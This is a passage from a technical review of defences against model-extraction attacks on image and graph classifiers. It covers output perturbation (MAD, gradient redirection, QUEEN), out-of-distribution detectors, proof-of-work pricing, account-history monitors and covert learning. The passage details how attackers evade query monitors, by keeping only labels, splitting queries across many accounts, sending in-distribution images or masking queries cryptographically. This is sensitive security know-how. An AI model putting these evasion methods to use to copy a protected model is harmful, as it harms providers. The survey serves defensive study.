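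Gradient redirection is less reliable for graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) found that it was the only defence tested that consistently lowered a copy's agreement with the victim, and only on two datasets where the victim was itself fragile. On other graphs, agreement stayed the same or rose slightly. Whether a defence helped or hurt depended on both models' architectures and the graph's structure, so a provider could not count on the result for image classifiers to hold for graphs.

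### The cost of each query

For every class, MAD runs a separate backward pass through the stand-in to compute gradients. Orekondy and colleagues found that the defence raised the time per answer from 1.9 to 8.6 milliseconds with 10 classes, and from 4.9 to 816 milliseconds with 256. Honest customers wait just as long, because the operator does not know who is copying.

Gradient redirection computes only the product $Gz$, not the whole of $G$. Double backpropagation obtains this product with about as much computation as three extra forward passes, regardless of the number of classes. On the bird classifier, Mazeika and colleagues timed GRAD² at 0.42 seconds per query and MAD at 2.66 seconds, using different hardware and networks from the earlier tests. For ten classes, the times were 0.04 and 0.15 seconds.

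A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for MAD to be usable. To protect a translation model, researchers in 2020 sampled a handful of candidate answers and returned the most misleading one. Mazeika and colleagues criticise this workaround because it still takes a lot of computation and the answer it picks may be far from the best choice. Antidistillation sampling later applied the idea of calculating on a stand-in model to text written by language models.

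Another way to save time is to do the optimisation in advance. *BODAME* (2021) optimises once, against stand-in attackers, and then uses the resulting model for every query. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) also builds its defence into the victim's weights. It criticises earlier methods for needing too much computation, and MAD in particular for reducing accuracy for honest users.

### Attackers who keep only the label

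As with the reverse sigmoid, attackers can discard the probabilities. In the running example, the service returns (0.41, 0.20, 0.39), but the attacker trains on (1, 0, 0). This discards the 0.39 chosen for dog and reduces the turn from 64 degrees to 9.

Orekondy and colleagues saw this happen to MAD-argmax on CIFAR-10, where a copy trained on the labels alone recovered up to 100% of its original accuracy. Plain MAD kept the label-only copy nine points below a copy of the undefended model. It can do so only because it sometimes changes the top class, which is all a label-only attacker sees. This reduces the victim's accuracy less than the copy's, probably because a limited perturbation budget can change the top class only when the victim's confidence is low, and that happens more often on an attacker's unfamiliar images than on a customer's ordinary ones.

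Mazeika and colleagues tested GRAD² on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against copies trained only on the victim's labels, using queries unrelated to the victim's task. When the defence could change the probabilities only slightly, label-only copies did worse than ordinary ones because the probabilities still carried useful information. As the permitted change grew, label-only copies lost less accuracy than ordinary ones. Mazeika and colleagues call the defence robust because discarding the probabilities hurt the attacker in most settings, but an attacker can train both kinds of copy and keep the better one.

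Later tests by other teams compared MAD with simply returning labels. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, a defence aimed at attackers who try to reconstruct the original answers, ran MAD with the top class preserved and a budget of 1. Knockoff Nets attackers with 50,000 queries obtained these copies:

| Victim | No defence | Trained on MAD's probabilities | Trained on labels only |
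|---|---|---|---|
| 256 classes of object | 83.0% | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| Birds | 71.3% | 49.9% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 59.4% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

The 256 object classes were the only case in which MAD's probabilities harmed the copy more than returning none would have, and the attacker could recover six points there by ignoring them. On CIFAR-100, returning no probabilities would have protected a provider better.

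Falsifying answers more aggressively does not remove the problem. In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) try to reverse the copy's update completely on the queries they judge most revealing. They average the answers of several stand-ins to estimate the copy's current answer, $h$, and serve the valid list of probabilities closest in direction to $2h-y$. If the copy really does answer $h$, serving exactly $2h-y$ would produce the update $h-y$, the reverse of the true $y-h$. In the running example, the served list is roughly (0, 0.45, 0.55), the last row of the first table.

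On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on QUEEN's probabilities was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes. The victim's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.0%. A copy trained on the labels alone reached 81.2%, compared with 83.8% when the service returned unaltered labels.

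## 2020–2024: Penalising only unfamiliar queries

MAD and gradient redirection alter the answer to every query, including those from honest customers. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) proposes answering most queries truthfully and falsifying only the answers to queries unlike the victim's training data.

Penalising only unfamiliar queries relies on the attacker being short of data. Someone with a large labelled collection of animal photographs could train an animal classifier without stealing one, so a thief probably sends other images, such as photographs of furniture or computer-generated pictures, while customers send photographs of animals. If the service can tell these queries apart, it can give completely wrong answers for the unfamiliar images and exact answers for the animals, so customers are unaffected.

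Kariyappa and Qureshi treated low confidence from the victim as the sign of an unfamiliar query. Confidence here means the highest probability in the answer, which is 0.70 for the picture in the running example. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave high confidence to most CIFAR-10 test pictures, but clearly lower confidence to the CIFAR-100 pictures sent by a Knockoff Nets attacker and the altered pictures sent by a JBDA attacker.

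### Adaptive Misinformation

The defence compares the confidence $y_{\max}$ with a threshold $\tau$. It also runs a second network, the misinformation model $M$, and serves a mixture of the two networks' answers:

$$\tilde y=(1-\alpha)\,V(x)+\alpha\,M(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu\,(y_{\max}-\tau)}} .$$

Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu=1000$, which makes the formula almost a switch. With a threshold of 0.60, the cat picture at 0.70 gets the victim's true answer, since $\alpha$ is practically zero. With a threshold of 0.75, it gets the misinformation model's answer. The defence noticeably mixes the two answers only when the confidence is within about 0.005 of the threshold.

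The misinformation model learns from the victim's training pictures to give the correct class a low probability. For a picture with true class $y$, its loss is $-\log(1-M_y(x))$. A model that gives "cat" 0.70 for a picture of a cat has a loss of 1.20, and one that gives it 0.02 has a loss of 0.02. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted answers unrelated to the victim's, because MAD's altered answers still contain some correct information. When they increased MAD's distortion until the victim's accuracy fell to zero, copies of the digit and flower classifiers were still right about half the time.

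Confidence alone is an unreliable sign, because neural networks often give high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in their training data. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore trained the victim with outlier exposure, a technique that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, had developed for detecting strange inputs in general. The defender collects outlier reference data $D_{\text{out}}$ and minimises

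$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_V}\big[-\log V_y(x)\big]+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log V_k(x')\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest when the victim gives all $K$ classes the same probability. For a photograph of a chair, the output (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) adds 1.42 to the second term and a uniform output adds 1.10, so training moves the victim towards the uniform output. Hendrycks and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$ for images.

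They measured detectors with two metrics that later work also uses. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal input, so guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that are wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers.

Outlier exposure reduced the false-alarm rate (FPR95) of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over eight kinds of outlier, and barely changed its accuracy. But the average includes easy cases such as random noise. CIFAR-100, the usual source of queries in tests of CIFAR-10 defences, was the hardest of the eight, and the rate there fell only from 43.5% to 28.0%.

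The choice of reference data also mattered. The classifier learned to recognise new kinds of outlier from large, varied collections of real images, but not from training images with added noise. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved.

### What Adaptive Misinformation costs customers

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested their defence on four image classifiers against attackers using either Knockoff Nets, with 50,000 queries, or JBDA. The largest gain was on photographs of 17 kinds of flower. With the threshold set so that the victim was 91.1% accurate, the Knockoff Nets copy reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under MAD at the same victim accuracy. The undefended victim was 98.2% accurate, so the defence lowered accuracy for customers by seven points. A lower threshold reduces this loss but lets more of the attacker's queries through. Against JBDA attackers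 who trained on labels alone, the defence was only as good as MAD or slightly better.

Customers lose accuracy because the model can have low confidence in a picture that is unlike its training data or in one that shows an ordinary animal in poor light. The cat at 0.70 may have been photographed in poor light, and with a threshold of 0.75 the customer who submitted it receives a false answer with no warning.

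An attacker might try to identify the victim model's real answers by their high confidence, since the victim answers when it is confident. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that few of the attacker's queries get a real answer, so the attacker would need to send many more queries. They also suggest that the defender could sharpen the misinformation model's probabilities or smooth the victim's until the two are hard to tell apart. They did not test either remedy, and smoothing would distort the probabilities that honest customers receive.

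### An ensemble that disagrees about strange inputs

In *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021) replaced the threshold with five models trained to agree on familiar pictures and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Only one model answers each query. An animal classifier built this way might label one photograph of a chair "cat" and the next "dog", depending on which model answered. A copy trained on such labels has no consistent pattern to learn that would help it classify real animals.

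The five models $f_1,\dots,f_5$ train together. On the victim's training data, each minimises the ordinary cross-entropy. On outlier reference data, they minimise a diversity loss,

$$\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\Big(\cos\big(f_a(x'),\,f_b(x')\big)\Big),$$

where the cosine is 1 for two identical lists of probabilities and 0 for lists with no class in common. For (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) it is 0.11. Five models make ten pairs, so the loss is 3.30 when all five answers are the same and 2.30 when no two overlap.

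An attacker who could send the same picture to all five models could average their answers and remove most of the disagreement. To prevent this, a small secret network, trained on an unrelated task, classifies each picture, and its output determines which model responds. For the CIFAR-10 service, this network was trained to read house numbers. The digit it predicts for a picture of a frog is meaningless, but that digit and the network's confidence in it select the model. Rotating or brightening the picture slightly usually leaves the selection unchanged.

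Kariyappa and colleagues compared the ensemble with Adaptive Misinformation, with the victim models matched for accuracy. They also tested an adaptive attacker who sent five strongly altered versions of each picture and averaged the answers. The table gives the accuracy of copies made with Knockoff Nets.

| Victim | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Ensemble | Ensemble, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
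| Handwritten digits | 90.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| Clothing | 34.8% | 27.5% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 77.2% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers | 69.9% | 27.2% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

The ensemble did better than Adaptive Misinformation on every dataset except flowers, and its own accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the undefended victim's. It also worked against attackers who kept only the top class, because its labels were inconsistent as well as its probabilities. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 copies fell from 73.6% to 55.0%.

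The defence does less well in the last column, where averaging recovered about four fifths of the accuracy the CIFAR-100 copy had lost, and more than half for digits and flowers. Kariyappa and colleagues still call the defence effective against adaptive attackers, because averaging requires five times as many queries and never quite reached the undefended result. At the prices in earlier sections, though, five times 50,000 queries would cost a few hundred dollars.

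JBDA attackers were harder to confuse, even without averaging. On pictures of clothing, the ensemble reduced the accuracy of their copied model only from 73.3% to 72.3%. JBDA queries are altered versions of real examples, and the ensemble's models had been trained to agree on real examples.

The provider has to train and store five models instead of one. Each answer needs little extra computation, because only the selected model and the small secret network run.

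### Making suspicious queries expensive

Both defences give wrong answers to any honest customer whose picture looks strange. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, kept every answer exact but required the customer's computer to spend time solving a puzzle before receiving it. The puzzles get harder the more the customer's queries reveal about the victim's training data, compared with ordinary queries.

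To estimate how much a query reveals, the provider divides the training data into separate parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on the class of every incoming picture. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers for digits and house numbers and 50 for CIFAR-10. If nearly all the teachers agree, no single training picture can have decided the vote, so the answer reveals little about any one training picture. A close vote reveals more because slightly different data could have changed the result.

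The calculation comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a published result discloses about individual records. Let $n_i$ be the number of votes for class $i$ and $i^*$ the winning class. If random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ entered every count, the probability of a different winner would be at most

$$\frac12\sum_{i\neq i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right),$$

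where erfc is the complementary error function, which measures the tail of a bell curve. With $\sigma=10$, a vote of 175 for cat, 50 for fox and 25 for dog gives practically zero. A vote of 100, 85 and 65 gives 0.15. The query's privacy cost rises with this probability, and the service adds up the costs for each account. The noise is only an accounting device, and the customer receives the victim's own answer.

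Unfamiliar images split the vote, which raises the cost assigned to the user who sends them. After 10,000 queries to the digit classifier, a customer sending real digits had accumulated a cost of 2,576, while an attacker sending ImageNet photographs had accumulated 5,301.

The service then compares the account's total with the total expected from an ordinary customer after the same number of queries. The required solving time grows as $1.0075^x$, where $x$ is the difference, so it doubles with every 93 units. The puzzle is a version of Hashcash, the scheme behind Bitcoin mining. The service sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer tries different endings until a scrambling function turns the full string into a number that begins with $k$ zero bits. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, while checking the solution takes one. The service can control the solving time fairly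 closely by choosing $k$.

The table compares customers with attackers. Its last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers, which can be calculated for customers too.

| Victim and sender | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Digits, Knockoff Nets | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
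| House numbers, customer | 24,000 | 14 minutes | 14 minutes | 95.6% |
| House numbers, Knockoff Nets | 24,000 | 14 minutes | 9.3 hours | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, customer | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, data-free attack | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

Customers waited between 3% and 23% longer, well within the doubling that Dziedzic and colleagues were willing to accept. The Knockoff Nets attackers waited 40 to 290 times as long. Even so, 24 hours of computing is a modest requirement for a copy with 87.8% accuracy. An attacker can also use faster hardware or split the puzzles among several machines. An attacker who already has unlabelled pictures from the victim's own field is delayed about as little as a customer.

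Customers and attackers can have similar privacy costs. On CIFAR-10, the privacy cost of 9,000 Knockoff Nets queries was only 18% higher than the customer's, and a steep exponential function turned that small difference into a large penalty. The experiments represent honest customers with pictures drawn at random from the same collection as the training data. A real customer with a poor camera could easily accumulate a higher privacy cost and be penalised in the same way. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest replacing the single expected total with an upper and a lower bound if customers differ a lot.

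They also considered an attacker who knows the exact privacy cost of every picture and sends only those with the lowest. When the privacy cost was instead calculated from the most similar training pictures, such an attacker copied the house-number reader to 88.3% using ImageNet photographs, and spent no longer on puzzles than a customer would. The same strategy failed on digits and CIFAR-10, where the attacker still faced many hours of puzzles.

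An attacker can also avoid the penalty by splitting queries among accounts. The attacker's excess of 2,725 on digits, spread evenly over 100 accounts, would be about 27 per account, and $1.0075^{27}$ is only 1.2. Dziedzic and colleagues propose setting the penalty for each query separately when the defender suspects multiple accounts, but they leave testing this to future work.

The defence also adds processing time for the provider. Collecting the teachers' votes raised the time to process 64 pictures from 0.25 seconds to 1.03 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 2.17 seconds for house numbers.

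### SAME: reconstructing the query

SAME, which Xie and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2024, needs no outlier reference data, query histories, white-box access or retraining of the victim. In their tests, retraining lowered accuracy and lengthened training. The unmodified victim that SAME protects was 83.3% accurate and took 170 seconds to train. A victim trained with outlier exposure was 80.8% accurate and took 1,563 seconds, while the ensemble was 80.4% accurate and took 2,015 seconds.

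SAME first reconstructs the picture with a masked autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. The masked version must also fill in parts of the picture that are hidden from it. Xie and colleagues trained it on the victim's training pictures for 500 passes, minimising the squared difference between each picture $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$. A network trained only on cats, foxes and dogs should restore the missing part of a cat better than the missing part of a chair, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar query.

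This test misses JBDA, because the autoencoder reconstructs its slightly altered pictures almost as well as ordinary ones. Xie and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary model, $A$, with the same architecture as the victim. It sees only reconstructions, and it learns to give the answers that the victim gives for the originals:

$$\min_A\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert V(x_i)-A(\hat x_i)\big\rVert^2 .$$

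On an ordinary picture the two models should agree. On a JBDA query they tend to give different answers. The full suspicion score combines both signs,

$$S(x)=a\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+(1-a)\,\big\lVert V(x)-A(\hat x)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $a$ sets their relative weight. Suppose the victim answers (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). If the auxiliary model gives (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) for the reconstruction, the second squared difference is 0.015. If it gives (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), the difference is 0.50 and the query looks suspicious even when the reconstruction is good.

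Xie and colleagues tried both refusing high-scoring queries and attaching puzzles to them. They report that SAME harmed honest users less than the other detectors did.

They compared SAME with outlier exposure and with the ensemble, which they turned into a detector by measuring how much its models disagreed. The results for CIFAR-10 with 6,000 malicious queries were as follows.

| Attack | Measure | Outlier exposure | Ensemble | SAME |
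|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | AUROC | 77.38% | 71.72% | 84.03% |
| Knockoff Nets | FPR95 | 60.77% | 72.52% | 43.98% |
| JBDA | AUROC | 74.53% | 73.59% | 80.89% |
| JBDA | FPR95 | 64.37% | 71.35% | 56.68% |
| Data-free | AUROC | 74.02% | 80.35% | 97.64% |
| Data-free | FPR95 | 44.30% | 49.72% | 12.52% |

These values come from the paper's tables, but its text gives higher ones for SAME, including an AUROC of 92.53% against Knockoff Nets. On handwritten digits, SAME was far more accurate, with an FPR95 of 1.30% against Knockoff Nets and 27.40% against JBDA when the attacker sent 1,000 queries.

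SAME had the best score in every row, but the comparison may understate how well outlier exposure works. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 28.0% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100 images, less than half the 60.77% in this table and lower than SAME's 43.98%. Their classifier was about 95% accurate and used a larger, more varied set of outliers. A provider with a strong victim model and good reference data might therefore do better with the older method.

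### Most flagged queries are honest

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare attacks are. Take SAME against Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, and suppose that 1% of 10,000 queries are malicious. At a threshold that catches 95% of malicious queries, SAME catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 43.98% of the 9,900 honest ones, or about 4,350. With $\pi$ for the malicious share, the probability that a flagged query is malicious is

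$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi+0.4398\,(1-\pi)},$$

which is 2.1% for $\pi=0.01$. Before the flag it was 1%. The detector has looked at the picture, reconstructed it and consulted a second model, and the query is still almost certainly honest. If half of all queries were malicious, the same detector at the same threshold would be right about 68% of its flags.

A 1% share of traffic is realistic for an attacker, who would reach it by sending 50,000 of the five million queries a service receives in a given period.

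AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares malicious and honest queries in pairs, regardless of how common each kind is. Xie and colleagues varied the share of malicious queries in a separate test on CIFAR-10. As that share increased from 1% to 50%, AUROC rose only from 86.91% to 89.39%, while the precision of the flags, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 50.91% to 94.23%. At the 1% share, catching 95% of malicious queries meant flagging 61.20% of honest ones, more than in the calculation above.

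A provider can raise the threshold to flag only the most extreme queries. The average precision of about 51% suggests that many of those would be malicious, but more of the attack would get through.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the penalty. If the service refused flagged queries, it would leave 44% of its customers' pictures unanswered. A puzzle would only delay the answers. Adaptive Misinformation would give customers false answers without their knowing, so it needs a much more accurate detector than a puzzle does.

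Combining evidence from several queries makes attackers easier to tell apart from customers. Of 20 queries from one account, SAME would flag about 19 if they came from the attacker and about nine if they came from an average customer. But this requires the query history that SAME was meant to avoid, and an attacker can spread the 20 queries over 20 accounts. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, look for accounts whose queries differ from the training data in similar ways. For language models, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares whole batches of traffic with past honest traffic. Detection is still difficult when attackers are rare. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested many such methods on real chat traffic and found none that both kept false alarms rare and reliably caught attackers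 who held 2.5% of accounts or fewer.

### What SAME still needs

SAME drops several requirements for the defender, but the defender still needs the victim's original training data, because the autoencoder and the auxiliary model both learn from it. A company that hosts a model for a client may not have this data. The defender also has to know the victim's architecture, which the auxiliary model uses, even though SAME never reads the victim's weights.

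The detector also depends on attackers' queries differing from the training data, and its tests make that difference easy to find. In the digit experiment, the honest queries came from MNIST, which had also supplied the training images, while the Knockoff Nets queries came from EMNIST, another collection of handwritten digits. SAME separated the two almost perfectly, although both contain the kind of images the model was built to classify. A real customer's digits would also come from a different source, and might look as suspicious as the attacker's. The false-alarm rates above therefore probably understate how often real customers would be flagged.

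The assumption persists in later work. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which protects graph neural networks, assumes that an attacker's queries are unfamiliar and requires outlier reference data and white-box access. *MISLEADER* (2025), however, does not assume that the queries are out-of-distribution.

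## 2020–2023: Attackers whose queries look like a customer's

Adaptive Misinformation, SAME and similar defences work only if an attacker's pictures differ from a customer's. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Buse Gul Atli and colleagues examined what happens as that difference shrinks. They put a detector in front of each of five image classifiers and ran the Knockoff Nets attack against them. The customers' pictures resembled the attacker's much more for some classifiers than for others.

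The attacker sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to each victim model and trained a copy on the probabilities it returned. The detector was a pre-trained network with a new final layer, trained to separate the victim's training pictures from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. Atli and colleagues then tested it using 10,000 other ImageNet photographs as the attacker's queries and the victim's ordinary test pictures as customers' queries.

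| Victim's task | Classes shared with ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Attack queries caught | Customer queries passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | None | 71.1% | 53.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | None | 98.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | None, but related | 94.6% | 88.2% | 96% | 96% |
| Birds | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 93% | 93% |
| 256 classes of object | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 63% | 56% |

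The detector was nearly perfect for retinal scans and traffic signs but close to useless for everyday objects, where it would have refused 44% of customers' queries and still missed 37% of the attacker's. Two of three older outlier detectors caught more of that attack, 87% and 88%, when allowed to refuse the same share of customers' queries. But when set to pass 95% of customers' queries, all three caught only 5% to 13% of the attacker's. Replacing the attacker's ImageNet photographs with OpenImages, a collection the newer detector had never seen, changed that detector's results by three points at most. Its weakness was therefore attack pictures that showed the same things as customers' pictures, rather than pictures from an unfamiliar source.

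Atli and colleagues also found conditions that hurt the attacker. Copies were much worse when the victim was not itself built on a public pre-trained network. A small traffic-sign reader trained from scratch was 91.5% accurate, and its copy was 54.5% accurate. In one test, returning only labels cut the bird copy's accuracy from 54.8% to 18.0%. It barely affected the traffic-sign copy, probably because a label contains less of the full answer with 200 classes than with 43. When the attacker queried the other four victims with retinal scans, the copies were only 3.9% to 41.9% accurate.

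Better pictures solve the last of these problems for the attacker, and they also defeat the detector. Someone who knows what a service does can collect the right kind of picture from search engines, public datasets or data vendors. If those pictures follow the same distribution as the customers', then for any detector that judges the picture alone,

$$\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{attacker}]=\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{customer}].$$

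If an attacker's queries look like a customer's, a provider that tolerates false alarms on 5% of honest queries will catch 5% of the attacker's queries. Atli and colleagues inferred this limit from the trend in their results and did not run the experiment. But Jagielski and colleagues had already shown how few queries such an attack may need when the attacker has the victim's CIFAR-10 pictures without the labels. Atli and colleagues conclude that a strong but realistic attacker can copy complex models without being detected, and they recommend more work on watermarks.

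Defences were slow to adapt. In June 2025, *MISLEADER* still described most of them as assuming that an attacker's queries are out-of-distribution. In his 2025 slides *Meta concerns in MLSecPriv*, N. Asokan, a co-author of both Atli's paper and PRADA, wrote of attempts to prevent or detect model stealing that "current solutions are not effective".

### One attacker, many accounts

If single queries reveal nothing, a provider can look for patterns across an account's whole history. PRADA measures the distance from each new picture to the nearest earlier picture in the same account. It assumes that these distances follow a bell curve for honest customers, and raises an alarm when an account's distances don't. A JBDA attacker's distances depart from the curve because the attacker keeps sending slightly altered versions of their own earlier pictures.

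But the attacker can send the original picture from one account and the altered version from another, so PRADA never compares them. Each account may also send too few queries for PRADA to test. Yao and colleagues ran PRADA against six attacks on four victims. With 500 queries at a time, it detected 97% to 100% of JBDA batches, but with 50 at a time it detected no attacks. An attacker with 50,000 queries and 1,000 accounts needs to send only 50 queries from each account.

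PRADA also depends on the queries being related to one another. Knockoff Nets sends unrelated photographs, and even when PRADA examined 500 queries at a time, it caught at most 28% of those batches, including on CIFAR-10, where it flagged 36% of honest batches.

Another early monitor trains a local model on each customer's queries and answers, and measures how closely that model matches the victim. This should work whatever the attacker sends, but Yao and colleagues found that it gave high readings for honest customers too. Ordinary queries reveal so much about the victim that a customer who sends enough of them unintentionally collects the material for a good copy.

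Atli's detector keeps no query history, so extra accounts do not help an attacker evade it, but it works only if the attacker's queries look unfamiliar. Atli and colleagues considered making extra accounts expensive by charging every customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries. They rejected this because it would exclude customers who could not pay. They also thought identity checks and rate limits would only slow the attack.

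### FDINet's answer to colluding accounts

FDINet, the defence that Yao and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares accounts with each other. It first picks $K$ training pictures from each class that the victim classifies with high confidence, called anchors. When a query arrives and the victim labels it "cat", FDINet compares it with the cat anchors inside the victim network. With $F^l(x)$ for the output of the victim's layer $l$, the distance to anchor $j$ is

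$$I^l_j=\big\lVert F^l(x)-F^l(x_{\text{cat},j})\big\rVert .$$

For CIFAR-10, 100 anchors and five layers give 500 distances per query. A small network learns to distinguish the distances of training images from those of outlier reference data, and FDINet averages the network's outputs over a batch of queries from one account.

To find accounts that work together, FDINet runs a statistical test of whether the distances of two suspicious accounts have the same mean. If the test finds no significant difference, FDINet treats the accounts as one attacker, because queries made by the same method should deviate from the training data in the same way. Yao and colleagues simulated a service with 100 accounts, 2 to 20 of them colluding, and report more than 91% accuracy in identifying colluders.

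In that simulation, however, every account sent 50,000 queries, as many as a complete attack uses elsewhere in the paper. Attackers use many accounts so that each can send fewer queries. With less data, the test would find fewer significant differences, which FDINet would count as evidence of collusion. FDINet also could not distinguish Knockoff Nets from another attack that used the same pictures, so it could flag two unrelated attackers as colluders.

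The outlier reference data also made detection easier, because for three of the four victims it came from a separate part of the public collection that supplied the Knockoff Nets attacker's queries. Even so, FDINet did worst on CIFAR-10, where that collection partly overlaps with the victim's own data. There it caught 80% of Knockoff Nets batches of 50 queries, compared with 100% for traffic signs.

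Yao and colleagues then gave the attacker a few of the victim's training pictures and a public pre-trained network. The attacker adjusted every query until the network's internal features for it resembled those for a training picture. Detection of Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10 fell to 51% with one public network and 32% with another. Yao and colleagues call the decrease slight, but the defence missed about half to two thirds of the batches. Detection of the same attack on a skin-cancer classifier fell from 89% to 56–64%, while on traffic signs it stayed above 99%.

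An attacker without training pictures could hide the attack among harmless queries. Evading FDINet this way took 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. At the $1 to $2 per thousand queries that Orekondy and colleagues quoted, the extra queries would cost between $75 and about $480.

### Covert learning

Each of these attackers evades a particular detector. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed how to hide from every efficient detector, for certain kinds of model. Its motivating example is a biologist whose experiments are all public. She wants to choose experiments that teach her how a molecule behaves without teaching anything useful to others who see the experiments and their results.

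A covert learner must meet two requirements. First, with high probability, it must produce a model whose error is within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of that of the best model in some class. Second, its queries must hide its purpose. This means that an efficient program, called a simulator, can be given only randomly drawn inputs with their correct answers and still produce a record that no efficient observer can distinguish from the learner's real one. Since the observer could have produced an equivalent record without the learner, it gains nothing from watching.

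Covert learning is interesting only where random examples are not enough to learn from, because the observer sees random examples. The learner must then choose its queries and still make them look random.

The disguise comes from a problem called learning parity with noise, or LPN. Take a secret string of bits $s$. For each random string $a$, someone adds up the bits of $a$ at the positions where $s$ has a 1, reports whether the sum is odd or even, and occasionally reports the wrong answer:

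$$b=\langle a,s\rangle\oplus e .$$

Here $\oplus$ is addition in which $1\oplus1=0$, and $e$ is 1 with a small probability. Elementary algebra would recover $s$ if there were no errors. With errors, nobody knows an efficient way to find $s$ or even to distinguish the reports from coin tosses, and cryptographers assume that none exists.

Canetti and Karchmer use such reports to mask queries. Suppose the victim takes strings of $n$ bits and computes a parity, meaning that its answer $f$ is the sum of a few relevant bits. The learner wants to ask about a string $q$. It first obtains answers for $n$ random strings $x_1,\dots,x_n$, then draws a secret $s$ and a sparse error string $e$, and sends

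$$q'=q\oplus s_1x_1\oplus\dots\oplus s_nx_n\oplus e .$$

If LPN is hard, $q'$ looks like another random string, even to an observer who has seen every $x_i$. But the learner knows $s$, and a parity of a sum is the sum of the parities:

$$f(q')=f(q)\oplus s_1f(x_1)\oplus\dots\oplus s_nf(x_n)\oplus f(e).$$

It can subtract the answers it already has and recover $f(q)$, unless the errors hit relevant bits an odd number of times.

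A four-bit example shows the steps, although strings this short hide nothing. Let the victim's answer be the sum of bits 1 and 3. The learner wants to know whether bit 1 matters, so $q=1000$. It has already asked about 0110 and 1101 and received 1 for both. These two strings sum to 1011. An error in bit 2 turns that into 1111, and adding $q$ gives 0111, which the learner sends. The victim answers 1. The learner adds the two earlier answers and gets $1\oplus1\oplus1=1$, the correct answer for 1000. If the error had fallen on bit 3, the result would have been wrong, but the learner can ask again under fresh masks and take the majority.

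The learner cannot unmask a decision tree's answers one by one, as it can a parity's, so it combines many masked answers to find which small groups of bits have a parity that correlates with the tree's output. These correlations remain detectable through the masking noise for groups of up to about $\log n$ bits. The sign of a weighted sum of those parities then predicts nearly as well as the best small decision tree. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025, with Karchmer as a co-author) later extended the model to learning from quantum data.

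### Karchmer's theorem

Canetti and Karchmer had already pointed out that a covert learner would get past defences that monitor queries. Karchmer (2022), in *The Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction*, made this into a general result, which he published the next year as *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence is one that tries to detect copying by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Karchmer defines two properties that a provider would want from it:

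- The defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely.
- The defence is sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse engineering the model.

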